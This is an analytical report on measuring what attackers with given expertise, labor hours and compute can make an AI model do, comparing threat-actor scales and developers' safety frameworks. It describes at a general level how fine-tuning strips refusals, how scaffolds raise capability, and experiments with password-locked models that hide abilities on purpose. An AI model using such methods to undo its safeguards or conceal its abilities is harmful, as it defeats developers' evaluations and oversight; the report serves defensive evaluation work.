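# Attacker expertise and skilled labor hours as a measure of what an AI model can be made to do

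## What does it mean to say that a capability is within reach of a given attacker?

Developers of large AI models, and some governments, test the models for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network. The results depend partly on who does the testing, because prompting, added tools and further training can bring out abilities that a released model does not show, and this work takes skill and time. A statement that a model "can" or "cannot" do something dangerous is therefore incomplete without a description of the attacker, and some developers now include one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) surveys the safety policies of twelve developers. The company Magic gives one of the more detailed descriptions, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months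 and a million dollars' worth of computing time, or "compute".

A modification budget is a limit on the resources someone may use to change or steer a model when we assess what they can make it do. The limit may apply to compute, data, money or skilled labor.

### Weights, prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly small program that uses them to turn input text into output text. Training sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the model's output with examples, or scoring it, and adjusting the weights slightly to improve the output. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the running model, while others publish the weights. As Zhang notes, the developer of a published ("open-weight") model can no longer monitor its use or take it back, and anyone with suitable hardware can continue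 adjusting the weights.

Elicitation is work that brings out a model's abilities through prompting, tool scaffolds, or fine-tuning. Prompting is the simplest method. It means choosing the text given to the model, such as a clearer instruction, a few worked examples, or a request to reason step by step. A tool scaffold is software around the model that lets it run programs, search the web, or check and retry its own work. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data or tasks, and unlike the other two methods, it changes the model's weights.

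The gains can be large even without fine-tuning. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long paper from Google DeepMind, cite work by Glazunov and Brand, who raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times with tools, step-by-step reasoning and some other techniques. (A gain that large is only possible from a low starting score, so it probably says as much about how badly the plain setup did as about how good the scaffold was.)

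### Refusal removal and capability training

Fine-tuning can serve two purposes, which require rather different expertise. Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests. Refusal removal undoes that training so that the model answers, but it adds no skill. Capability training makes the model better in a chosen domain. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, their study of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss.

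Removing a model's refusals takes some ML expertise (skill in machine learning) but hardly any domain expertise (skill in the field of harm, such as virology or network security). Any virology knowledge the model has is already in its weights, so the person doing the work only has to recognise whether the model complied. Removal also takes little work. Shah and colleagues say that attackers with the weights can easily strip out current safeguards by fine-tuning, and they cite evidence that the later stages of training, where developers teach refusal, have a shallow effect compared with the long first stage. For many open models, somebody has already published an "uncensored" version, so the next attacker needs to do little more than download it.

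Capability training is harder because someone has to assemble problems from the domain with correct solutions, or find a way to score the model's attempts. A person who cannot tell a sound laboratory protocol from a flawed one will struggle to do either beyond what public datasets offer. Wallace and colleagues say that building some of their own biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have.

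*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) draws a related distinction between latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can elicit, and absent ones, which the model needs explicit training to acquire. Removing refusals uncovers a latent capability, while capability training may supply an absent one. In practice the two cases are hard to tell apart. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, point out that when fine-tuning defeats safety training, it is not always clear whether the fine-tuning brought out a hidden ability or taught a new one.

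They got around this by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the good answers without the password. On tasks that called for a long answer, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while a multiple-choice test took a few hundred demonstrations. These were small models, and the experimenters had hidden the abilities themselves, so the numbers may not apply to abilities hidden by some other process. Still, the results show that very little fine-tuning can change whether a model appears able to do a task.

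### Capability under a budget

An attacker has no reason to care whether an ability was latent or absent. The price is what matters, and a definition can be built on it:

> A model has capability C at level s under budget B if some sequence of modifications that stays within B makes the model score at least s.

The score is on some agreed test of C, and "modifications" covers prompts and scaffolds as well as changes to the weights. In symbols, let $M$ be the model, $m$ a sequence of modifications, $c(m)$ its cost, and $S_C$ the score. The model has the capability under the budget if

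$$\max_{m:\; c(m)\le B} S_C\big(m(M)\big) \;\ge\; s.$$

The left-hand side never falls as $B$ grows, because an attacker with a larger budget can do everything a smaller budget allows. So for each level $s$ that the model can reach, there is a smallest budget at which it does so, and the capability is within reach of any attacker with at least that budget.

Without $B$, the claim that some modification would make a model dangerous is true of every model large enough to hold the ability, so it doesn't help a developer decide whether to release a particular one. Two models of the same design differ only in the values of their weights, and training can change every one of those values. Unlimited retraining can therefore turn a model that writes children's stories, or even a network of random numbers, into an expert in network intrusion. Raising $B$ also stops being useful once modifying the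 model takes more resources than reaching the same level of capability from another starting point, such as another open model or a hired expert, because the model then contributes nothing to the attack.

Three other definitions also include what amounts to a budget, but none puts a number on it. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses a capability if it performs the task under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. For example, the prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. They add that this definition captures what someone could exploit through ordinary access to a running model, but misses what a person with the weights could easily bring out by fine-tuning. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) allows fine-tuning,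 but only on a dataset far smaller than the one used in the original training, so its budget is in data. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls for tests of a "reasonable range" of the ways in which a malicious party could "feasibly" modify the model.

Because of the word "some" in the definition, it is much easier to show that a capability is within reach than to show that it is not. One success within the budget is enough, but failed attempts show only that those attempts did not work, because there may be a better prompt that nobody has found.

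Whether a capability is within an attacker's reach depends on what it takes to find a prompt that unlocks it, including the hours spent on failed attempts and the knowledge that suggested where to look. If we counted only the effort of typing the prompt, a capability that one obscure sentence could unlock would be within reach of every attacker, including those who would never find the sentence.

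### If the model "tried"

On a long-standing philosophical analysis, a person is able to do something if she would do it were she to try. This carries over to language models if "trying" is defined without assuming that the model wants anything. In this sense, a model "tries" to do a task when the task best explains its output. One can test for this by checking that the answer changes when the problem changes but not when only the wording does. The model has the capability if, under some conditions (such as a particular prompt or way of sampling its answers), it reliably succeeds when it "tries".

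This account handles refusals well. A model with safety training rarely "tries" to help with a weapon, but it might well succeed if it did, so it still has the capability. Removing refusals changes how often the model tries, but its success rate when it tries stays about the same. The account also excludes high scores that come from memorising a test, because a model that has done so will give the old answer to an altered question.

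The "trying" test, which says a model has a capability if it would succeed when it tried, describes the model alone, regardless of who is using it. It treats a fine-tuned model as a new model with its own capabilities. Someone deciding whether to publish weights has to worry about those new models, because attackers will make them. Suppose, though, that refusal training worked so well that nobody could ever get the model to try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it would be odd to call the model dangerous for that reason. If we instead define capability by what an attacker can get from the model with a given budget of expertise and labor hours, this case is easy, because the capability is out of everyone's reach. The two accounts are compatible and probably work best together. The "trying" test helps to decide what should count towards the score, and the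 budget determines which modified versions of the model an evaluator has to consider.

### Why the budget needs labor in it

Compute is the easiest resource to measure, in hours on a graphics processor (GPU) or in arithmetic operations. Data can be counted in examples, but their number doesn't measure how useful they are. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned on demonstrations that were often wrong, or that the model could not imitate well, performance stayed lower however many demonstrations they used. Some data is also unavailable to the evaluator. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example of a state with a private database of software vulnerabilities. Money pays for compute, data and labor, but it is an imperfect common unit because a person planning a mass-casualty attack can't advertise for a virologist the way a company can.

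Labor should be counted as well because the same model and the same GPU allowance yield different results depending on who uses them. Somebody has to choose the data, build the scaffold, notice that a training run has gone wrong and decide what to try next. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes a more general point: a measured rate of harmful output depends on how the testers elicited, sampled and scored the output, and on what threat they had in mind, as well as on the model. People design the elicitation procedure, so their skill affects the measured rate. Zhang also reports a warning from RAND researchers that small differences in participants' expertise can have large and unexpected effects in evaluations of AI in biology. That warning is about tests in general rather than attackers who retrain a model, but it would be surprising if skill mattered less for those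 attackers.

In an invented example with made-up numbers, a developer publishes a model, and three attackers each get four weeks and 2,000 GPU-hours. Their labor is measured in person-hours. On a test scored from 0 to 100, the released model scores 5, mostly because it declines to answer.

| Attacker (invented) | Labor | GPU-hours used | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 160 person-hours | 50 | 30 |
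| Competent ML engineer | 160 person-hours | 1,200 | 45 |
| Specialist team (three ML engineers, two domain experts) | 800 person-hours | 2,000 | 70 |

The novice finds a copy of the model from which someone else has removed the refusals, but can't get any further. He leaves most of his compute idle because he doesn't know how to use it. The engineer removes the refusals herself, builds a scaffold and fine-tunes the model on public data. The team writes new training problems, and its domain experts catch wrong answers that look right.

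If the level that worries the developer is 60, the capability is within reach of only the team, but if it is 40, the engineer can reach it too. A budget that listed only compute would not distinguish the three attackers. One that listed only hours would not distinguish the novice from the engineer, who worked equally long, so the budget has to include the attacker's expertise as well. The table does not show how much of the team's lead came from its skill and how much from its extra 640 person-hours.

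### How much elicitation is enough?

An evaluator who accepts all this still has to pick a value for $B$. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues wrote that elicitation aims to find the score the model would likely reach with about as much enhancement as "a motivated bad actor would carry out". They concede that there is no clear boundary on how much to do, because there will always be another way to improve the model's performance. A conservative evaluator could put in more "quality-weighted" effort than the attacker is likely to, but they think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort for improving safety. They leave the right amount as an open question.

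The term "quality-weighted" implies that an hour of one person's work may be worth several of another's, but the paper gives no weights. The conservative policy is safe in that an attacker will probably fail where better people working longer have failed, but this is not guaranteed. The attacker may have data that the evaluator lacks, or may attack two years later with a technique that nobody knew at the time of the test. Shah and colleagues themselves raise the second risk as a reason for eliciting actively before release. The worry about waste seems right for a model that the developer can withdraw or patch, but less convincing for a model whose weights are published, since attackers can work on it for as long as they like.

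Microsoft's safety framework has a rule, similar to DeepMind's, that evaluators should extrapolate from the resources they use for elicitation to those available to the relevant attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives that part of the framework 75% and asks for more detail on what those resources are, including the compute for fine-tuning. The missing detail affects even small decisions in test design. Zhang asks whether an evaluator should give the model five attempts at a task or a hundred, which depends on how long the attacker can keep trying and how much he can pay.

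## Which kinds of attacker do existing threat models describe?

An evaluator choosing a value for $B$ can draw on threat models, which are descriptions that defenders of computer networks and power plants have long written of the attackers they expect. A few specify how many people the attacker has, how long they work and how much money they can spend. But these threat models mostly describe people breaking into computers or buildings, so they leave out some of what an evaluator of AI models needs.

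### RAND's five levels

RAND, an American policy research organisation, sorts attacks on AI companies into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5 (RAND, 2024). It describes each level by comparing the operation to the work of a given number of people over a given time.

| Level | People | Skill | Time | Money (up to) | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 | Some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | None |
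| OC2 | 1 | Broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure |
| OC3 | 10 | Experienced information security professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure |
| OC4 | 100 | Experience in various professions, such as cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover |
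| OC5 | 1,000 | Expertise in such professions years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State-level infrastructure built over decades, plus state resources |

Hobbyist hackers belong in OC1, and many of the well-known criminal groups belong in OC3. The most capable states can run an OC4 operation more than a hundred times a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a few top priorities. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and applies them to the theft of research secrets.

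RAND wrote the levels for the theft, copying or mimicry of model weights, and it leaves out models whose weights are already public because they don't need to be stolen. It treats misuse after the theft as easy, since the thief needs only the compute to run the model and its architecture (the structure into which the weights fit), which he may be able to infer from the weights. That assumption is about right for refusal removal but not for capability training. RAND's budget covers the work of getting the weights, whereas a modification budget covers the work done afterward, which takes different skills. No level mentions machine learning, so a gifted ML researcher who has never broken into anything has no obvious place on the scale.

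Attackers differ in funding, expertise, workforce, access and infrastructure. RAND combines these into one scale, on which each level includes the capacities of the levels below, and acknowledges that this is a simplification. The scale works less well at OC3, which includes both ten-person criminal groups and disgruntled employees. An insider has far less money and skill than such a group but may already be able to open the files. RAND groups the two because a company has to invest about as much to defend against either. This is sensible for someone buying defences, but two attackers at the same level may have little in common.

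### Hours and dollars

RAND does not count person-hours, so the table below uses rough conversions. It takes several days to mean four eight-hour days, several weeks to mean four 40-hour weeks, and several months to mean four 160-hour months. It counts a full year as 2,000 hours and takes OC5's "years" to mean three years.

| Level | Person-hours | Money | Money per person-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
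| OC1 | 32 | $1,000 | $31 |
| OC2 | 160 | $10,000 | $63 |
| OC3 | 6,400 | $1 million | $156 |
| OC4 | 200,000 | $10 million | $50 |
| OC5 | 6 million | $1 billion | $167 |

From OC3 to OC4, the hours grow about 31-fold but the money only tenfold, so the rate in the last column falls by two thirds even though the operation is more capable. The rate can therefore be read as a wage that rises with skill only up to OC3.

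The vagueness of "several months" doesn't explain the drop, because reading it as anything from three to six months puts OC3 between $104 and $208 an hour, still at least twice the OC4 rate. A simpler explanation is that RAND chose round numbers. Every budget is a power of ten, and if the real figure for OC4 were nearer $30 million, the rate would be $150 an hour and the drop would disappear. The safer conclusion is that these levels have no fixed ratio of money to labor, so an evaluator who knows only one of the two cannot work out the other. The drop does not show that state agencies work cheaply.

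It is also unclear whether the budgets include wages. RAND's definitions give a "total budget" for "the specific operation" without mentioning wages. The word "total" suggests that they are included. But an intelligence agency pays its staff whether or not it attacks a particular company, and RAND lists existing infrastructure separately from the budget. RAND also notes that for states, the marginal cost of one more attack is much lower than the full cost, which includes developing the capability. If wages are included, OC4 has $100,000 per person for the year to cover pay and all other expenses, which seems low for experienced specialists. This is weak evidence that wages are not included, at least at the upper levels.

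For someone modifying a model, the difference can be large. Suppose an OC2 attacker has $10,000 and 160 hours, renting a GPU costs $2 an hour, and skilled labor costs $60 an hour (both prices are invented). If the attacker works for nothing, the money buys 5,000 GPU-hours. If the $10,000 also has to cover the labor, $9,600 goes on wages and the remaining $400 buys 200 GPU-hours. The same line in RAND's table thus allows either a fairly serious fine-tuning effort or a few short runs. Listing money and labor separately only helps if the table also states whether the money has to cover the labor.

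### A ladder of cyber attackers

*Safety case template for frontier AI* describes how a developer might argue that a model is too weak at hacking to add unacceptable risk. It ranks attackers in seven levels, and the lower levels differ mainly in experience. The lowest is the Non-Technical Novice, such as a disgruntled worker who can't code. The next three are the Technical Non-Expert (such as a data analyst), the Cybersecurity Apprentice with one to three years in the profession, and the Cybersecurity Practitioner with three to ten. The fifth is the Cybersecurity Expert, which the template doesn't define, and the top two are grades of nation state.

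The bottom four rungs all have the same budget of up to $1,000. This makes the ladder better than RAND's scale for studying what skill alone adds, because in RAND's scale people, time, skill and money nearly all rise together. But the next budget the template gives is $1 million to $10 million, for a moderately resourced state, which leaves a large gap in the middle. A ten-person criminal group with several hundred thousand dollars can only belong with the undefined Expert, if anywhere.

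The template equates three of its attacker levels with RAND levels. The lowest match, between the Non-Technical Novice and OC1, is loose. RAND's OC1 attacker has some professional expertise in security and several days, while the novice has no technical skill and several weeks. With the conversions above, that is 32 hours of somewhat skilled work against 160 hours of unskilled work. The two might achieve about the same, but nobody has shown this, and calling them equivalent assumes that the novice's extra time makes up for the missing skill.

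The ladder also determines what counts as help from AI, because a model gives "uplift" if it lets an attacker perform like someone on a higher rung. A model that made a practitioner with three years of experience as good as one with nine would give no uplift, because both are on the same rung. A model that let an attacker do the same work ten times as often wouldn't count either. The template itself calls for a framework that covers larger and more frequent attacks.

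The template's most useful idea for this report is "prosaic underelicitation", which occurs when an evaluator elicits a model's capabilities less thoroughly than the attacker in question could reasonably be expected to. A week of prompting might therefore be enough if the attacker is a novice but far too little if the attacker is a state. Under the template, evaluators considering the most capable attackers should use the best known methods, including fine-tuning, and continue until further rounds bring diminishing returns.

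To apply this, the evaluator has to know how good each attacker is at elicitation, but the ladder mostly ranks people by their experience in cybersecurity. A data analyst on the second rung may well have fine-tuned a language model, while a practitioner two rungs higher, with ten years of defending networks, may never have trained one. The template describes modification skills directly only at the top, where well-resourced states fine-tune on private data and build specialised scaffolds. Attackers further down have commercial models and basic AI-enabled tools, although practitioners can adapt commercial software for testing security. This description may understate what a novice can obtain, because people now publish open models with the refusals already removed.

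### Sandia's matrix

The Generic Threat Matrix, an older scheme from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, avoids some of these problems by treating the attacker's attributes separately. Duggan, Thomas and colleagues presented it in *Categorizing Threat* (2007) so that intelligence agencies could warn the owners of power grids and other infrastructure without revealing secrets. An agency could tell a utility to prepare for a Level 3 threat without naming the group. Sandia's *Red Team Metrics* (2008), a set of slides, describes the same change in the laboratory's own security testing, from labels such as "cyber terrorist" to levels based on capability and resources.

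The matrix has eight levels, with Level 1 the most dangerous, and rates each on seven attributes. Three describe commitment: intensity (how much a group will risk, up to prison or death), stealth, and the time the group can devote to an attack. The other four are technical personnel, knowledge of computers, knowledge of physical systems ("kinetic" knowledge), and the ability to place someone inside a restricted system.

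Because the attributes stay visible, readers can see where the ranking involves a judgement. A Level 7 group has tens of technical people and can spend several years on an attack, but its knowledge is low. Level 6 has only one or a few people and several months, yet it ranks as more dangerous because its knowledge is intermediate. If Level 7 means ten people for three years and Level 6 means one person for four months, the labor is 60,000 person-hours against 640. In that case, Duggan and colleagues let one step of knowledge outweigh nearly a hundred times the labor, and they give no calculation for this. The order can also be wrong for a particular target. Level 3 has high computer knowledge and Level 2 only intermediate, so a defender concerned only with networks might reasonably fear Level 3 more.

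Duggan and colleagues leave money out of their seven attributes and treat it as a "multiplier" that can strengthen them, because currency changes in value and is hard to translate into capability. They also don't count proficiency that a group finds or buys outside as part of its knowledge, and they note that buying knowledge can make a group easier to detect. That fits an attacker who can't recruit openly. But leaving money out seems too strict for attacks that modify models, because rented compute is one of the main inputs and an attacker can buy it without explaining what it is for.

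Another of their assumptions fits AI badly. Threats with one or a few people never have high knowledge in the matrix, on the grounds that they have little capacity for sharing information or running a research programme. A single engineer who has read the published papers and works alone on open weights is an obvious attacker to consider, and the matrix can't represent her as an expert. (The general rule behind this, that groups with more technical people will have more knowledge, doesn't hold within the matrix either, as Levels 6 and 7 show.)

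### Who is the "novice" in a developer's framework?

AI developers' own documents set the capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards, but their terms for attackers are easy to misread. One example is "novice" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a "Critical" one could open unprecedented new ones. The AI Lab Watch post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reproduces the High threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it if it gives "novice" actors meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A novice here is anyone with "a basic relevant technical background".

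This novice is the person who receives the help. The threshold's wording leaves out who removed the model's refusals or built its scaffold, and how long that took. The same wording applies whether the novice uses the model as released or a version that a skilled engineer spent months improving.

The definition of a capability under a budget can be extended to keep the two people apart. Let $A$ be the person who modifies the model and $U$ the person who then uses it. Write $c_A(m)$ for what the modifications $m$ cost when $A$ makes them, and $S_C(m(M), U)$ for the score that $U$ reaches with the modified model. The capability is within reach if

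$$\max_{m:\; c_A(m)\le B} S_C\big(m(M),\,U\big) \;\ge\; s.$$

OpenAI's threshold describes $U$ and, in words, the level $s$, but it does not specify $A$ or $B$. Its description of $U$ is also incomplete because it omits how much time the user has, and a novice with a free weekend is a different user from one with a year off work.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of strongly defended systems and work out how to attack through them, without a person directing it at every stage. This leaves the user little to do during the attack, so their expertise matters less. But the definition applies to a model with "the right tools and access", and somebody has to supply those. Many more people can reach the capability if a competent programmer can supply them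 in an afternoon than if it takes a specialist team half a year.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also reproduces the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which uses expertise in another way. To reach it, a model must provide as much benefit, relative to 2024, as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The comparison to an engineer describes the model's output, not an attacker's expertise.

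Thresholds can also be based on the severity of harm. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its framework as addressing risks in proportion to their severity, with "Critical Capability Levels" for the threats that call for the strictest governance. In April 2026 it added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains. A threshold based on severity does not specify who could cause the harm or what resources they would need, so it still needs an attacker profile.

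These wordings may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework. Magic comes closer than most developers to describing the person who works on the model. The undergraduate it describes has a million dollars' worth of compute, far more than anyone would need just to ask a model questions. OpenAI also assumed a particular attacker in its tests of the open-weight model gpt-oss, but not in its threshold.

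### Machine learning and domain expertise

Labels such as "novice" and "expert" also don't specify which subject the person knows. For biology, an attacker can have or lack each of the two kinds of expertise, which gives four types of attacker.

| | Little ML expertise | Strong ML expertise |
|---|---|---|
| **Little biology** | Uses the released model, or a modified copy that someone else has published. Can't tell good answers from bad ones. | Removes refusals, builds scaffolds and fine-tunes on public data. Can't write new training problems or judge the output. |
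| **Strong biology** | Asks better questions and catches errors, but relies on other people's modifications. | Can write and check training problems, train the model on them, and direct the result. |

The skilled engineer who knows no biology, at the top right, is the hardest attacker to place using the existing descriptions. OpenAI's novice has "a basic relevant technical background". If "relevant" means relevant to biology, the engineer falls below the novice, even though he can do things to the model that the novice can't. If any technical training counts, he is a novice in the same sense as a biology student who has never written a program, and the threshold treats the two alike even though they would end up working with different models. RAND's levels don't help, since he may also know little about information security.

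The virologist at the bottom left raises the reverse problem. She isn't a novice, so a threshold about helping novices doesn't cover her. But if someone else has already removed the model's refusals, she may get further with it than the engineer, because she knows what to ask and when an answer is wrong. An evaluator who ranks attackers on one scale has to put one of the two above the other, but the right order depends on the task. The engineer is more capable of removing refusals, while the virologist is probably more capable of turning the model's advice into laboratory work.

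Together the engineer and the virologist could do most of what the attacker at the bottom right can do. They may not even need to meet, because he can publish a modified model and she can download it. If they work as a team, headcount alone doesn't describe what the team can do. Nine engineers and one virologist will not produce the same training data as five of each, and a group will do worse if its members can't talk freely. Duggan and colleagues account for communication in their personnel attribute, where a "tens of tens" threat consists of several small groups with only limited communication between them.

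Machine learning expertise overlaps more with cybersecurity than with biology. People in machine learning and cybersecurity both write software, and an ML engineer can probably learn the basics of network intrusion faster than the basics of virology. An attacker with expertise in both machine learning and the target field is therefore a more serious worry in cybersecurity, and an attacker profile written for biology shouldn't be reused there with only the field's name changed.

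### What a complete profile contains

An attacker profile lists the attacker's skills, number of people, working time, money, equipment and access. The gaps in the schemes above suggest splitting skill into two parts and adding a starting point. The last column of this table gives an example profile, with invented details, for "a competent ML engineer with four weeks".

| Entry | What to state | Example |
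|---|---|---|
| ML expertise | Experience with the kind of modification in question | Three years of fine-tuning language models at work |
| Domain expertise | Training and practice in the field of harm | School biology only |
| People | How many with each skill, and whether they can work together freely | One, alone |
| Working time | Person-hours, and the calendar period they fall in | 160 hours over four weeks |
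| Money | The amount, what it may pay for, and whether wages count | $10,000 for compute and data, no wages |
| Equipment | What the attacker already owns or has built | A laptop, no GPUs |
| Access | Weights or a paid service, and any private data | Published weights, public data |
| Starting point | Public methods, published modified models and AI tools available at the date of the test | No published version without refusals, one commercial coding assistant |

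The short phrase specifies about three of the eight entries: ML expertise, people and, roughly, working time. The other five could change the result substantially. For instance, if someone has already published a version of the model without refusals, the engineer can spend all 160 hours on capability training. The attacker's skill is also only part of the explanation for the theft of secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' experts judged several methods feasible even for an OC1 attacker, mainly because of human and process failures on the defender's side.

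If one person modifies the model and another uses it, each needs a profile. The user's profile can be shorter, but it should at least state their domain expertise, working time, money and any equipment that the harm itself requires, such as a laboratory.

A developer also has to estimate how many people fit the profile, because a profile describes a single attempt. RAND notes that its scores give the rough chance that a single operation succeeds, and that the chance of at least one success is higher when many operations are likely. If a hundred attackers try independently and each has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. But attackers who all rely on the same published method aren't independent and may well succeed or fail together.

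## How can expertise and working time be measured?

To test a model against an attacker profile, the evaluator finds people to stand in for the attacker and checks that they have the right skills and worked for the right length of time. Both checks are difficult because people with similar qualifications can differ several-fold in how fast they work, and "five weeks of work" can mean 200 person-hours or 800, depending on how many people did it.

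### Four measures of expertise

The easiest measure of expertise is a person's credentials and years of experience. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, relied on it when hiring professionals to work through software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used the professionals' times to express an AI system's ability as the length of task it can complete. Most of the professionals had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and the group averaged about five years of relevant experience, but Kwa and colleagues report that their skills varied a lot. Years of experience don't show what a person worked on. Someone with five years in machine learning may have spent all five on recommendation systems and never have fine-tuned a language model. Credentials can still go straight into an attacker profile because we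 can estimate how many people in the world have them, whereas nobody knows how many would reach a given score on an evaluator's own entrance exam.

Self-report is nearly as cheap. Evaluators can use a questionnaire to ask about the exact skill that matters, such as how many language models someone has fine-tuned, but they often can't check the answers. Paid studies also give applicants a reason to overstate their experience to get a place as an expert, or understate it to get a place as a novice.

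Everyone who takes a screening test answers the same questions, so their scores are comparable. But a test of knowledge may not predict practical work, and AI has made written tests harder to interpret. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on written and coding tests in biology from about 5% to over 17%. An applicant who takes a screening test at home with a chatbot may look more expert than they are. The effect also depends on the format, since assisted novices did no better than the others on one set of questions that called for long answers. The evaluator could forbid AI during the test, but that only makes sense if the profile describes what the attacker knows without AI.

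Speed or success on a standard task comes closest to what the evaluator wants to know. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, used a version of this measure in a hacking competition, treating a human team's place on the leaderboard as its level of expertise. They estimated how long human experts take to solve challenges that AI systems solve half the time. The answer depends on who counts as an expert, so they repeated the calculation for different shares of the top teams, and the estimates stayed within roughly the same order of magnitude. This is precise enough for a rough comparison with AI, but not for a modification budget, where an order of magnitude is the difference between four weeks and most of a year.

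Standard tasks also take hours of everyone's time, and a good result on one may only mean that the person had seen a similar problem before. Averaging over several tasks helps, although Siegmund, Peitek and colleagues warn in *Mastering Variation in Human Studies* that aggregated results can overrate or underrate how someone did on a single task. People can also finish sooner by doing worse work, so completion times are hard to interpret without scores.

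A sensible way to measure ML expertise is probably to combine years of relevant work with the time someone needs to reproduce a known fine-tuning result. The years help outsiders imagine the person, and the timed task checks that the experience was of the right kind.

### How a biology trial chose its novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers collected several of these measures for the same people, so the results give some idea of how well each one works.

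They recruited 153 adults around Boston through universities, social media and community events. Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. About 81% were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, a third from other sciences and technical subjects, and the rest from the humanities and elsewhere. "Novice" here means someone who lacks practice but not necessarily knowledge, so a biology student with two years of lectures and almost no laboratory time would qualify.

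The participants also rated their experience on a questionnaire that ran from 0 to 30. The group with AI averaged 5.0 and the group without it averaged 4.4. At the end of the trial, 127 of these novices took a test of nonverbal reasoning and averaged about 115, which is about one standard deviation above the general average of 100.

Only one of the laboratory tasks had enough successes for Hong and colleagues to analyse who succeeded. The experience score did not predict success. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher had 1.02 times the odds of succeeding (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.43). Self-reported experience with language models didn't predict success either (1.05 times the odds). The reasoning test did, with 1.91 times the odds for a score one standard deviation higher (interval 1.24 to 2.94).

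The trial excluded everyone with much experience, so experience varied little among the participants, and the result does not show that a reasoning test measures expertise better than experience does. If the trial had mixed students with professional virologists, experience would almost certainly have predicted success. The reasoning scores are also incomplete, because most of the people who dropped out early missed the test. The result does suggest that "novice" covers a wide range of ability even after careful selection, and that an evaluator who recruits near good universities may get stronger novices than the profile describes.

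Experts overestimated the novices in this study. Before the results were in, subject specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the participants without AI and 27% of those with it would complete the main sequence of tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked, so the experts had misjudged what a novice could do in the time. An evaluator who guesses how long a novice would need, without watching any novices, could easily make the same mistake.

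### How much do people differ?

Kwa and colleagues compared two groups on real work from one of METR's own code repositories. They gave some of it to both the staff who maintain the code and outside contractors from the same pool of hired professionals, then scored each solution from 0 to 1, where 0.25 means it needed small changes before anyone could use it.

| Issue | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Ratio | Contractor's score |
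|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 81 | 16 | 1 |
| 8 | 20 | 113 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 9, second part | 5 | 69 (on a slightly different version) | 14 | 1 |
| 11 | 5 | 93 | 19 | 0.75 |

Kwa and colleagues give the range as 5 to 18 times, rounding down. Across the four issues, the contractors needed 356 minutes in total and the maintainers 35, so the contractors took about ten times as long. Four issues is a very small sample, and small errors matter when the maintainer's time is only five minutes. If the maintainer actually took seven minutes on the first issue, the ratio would fall from 16 to 12. The lowest ratio in the table is probably too low, since the contractor hadn't quite finished the job.

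The contractors were qualified professionals, so a measure based on credentials would have missed most of this gap. They lacked familiarity with this code and the tools it used. The differences in minutes are more regular than the ratios. The contractors took between 64 and 93 minutes longer on every issue, whether the maintainer had needed five minutes or twenty. This looks more like a fixed amount of time spent learning the codebase than like working ten times more slowly. If so, unfamiliarity would add about 80 minutes to a job of any length, which would hardly matter in a four-week project. Four issues aren't enough to settle this, and larger codebases surely take longer to learn. But it would be unwise to multiply a red team's hours by ten because its members were new to the model.

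Familiarity also affects judgement. When maintainers scored the same solutions, their scores correlated at 88–91%, compared with 50–60% for contractors, who also took more than twice as long to score each one. Someone modifying a model has to judge its output repeatedly, so poor judgement can send the whole project in the wrong direction without showing up in any measure of speed.

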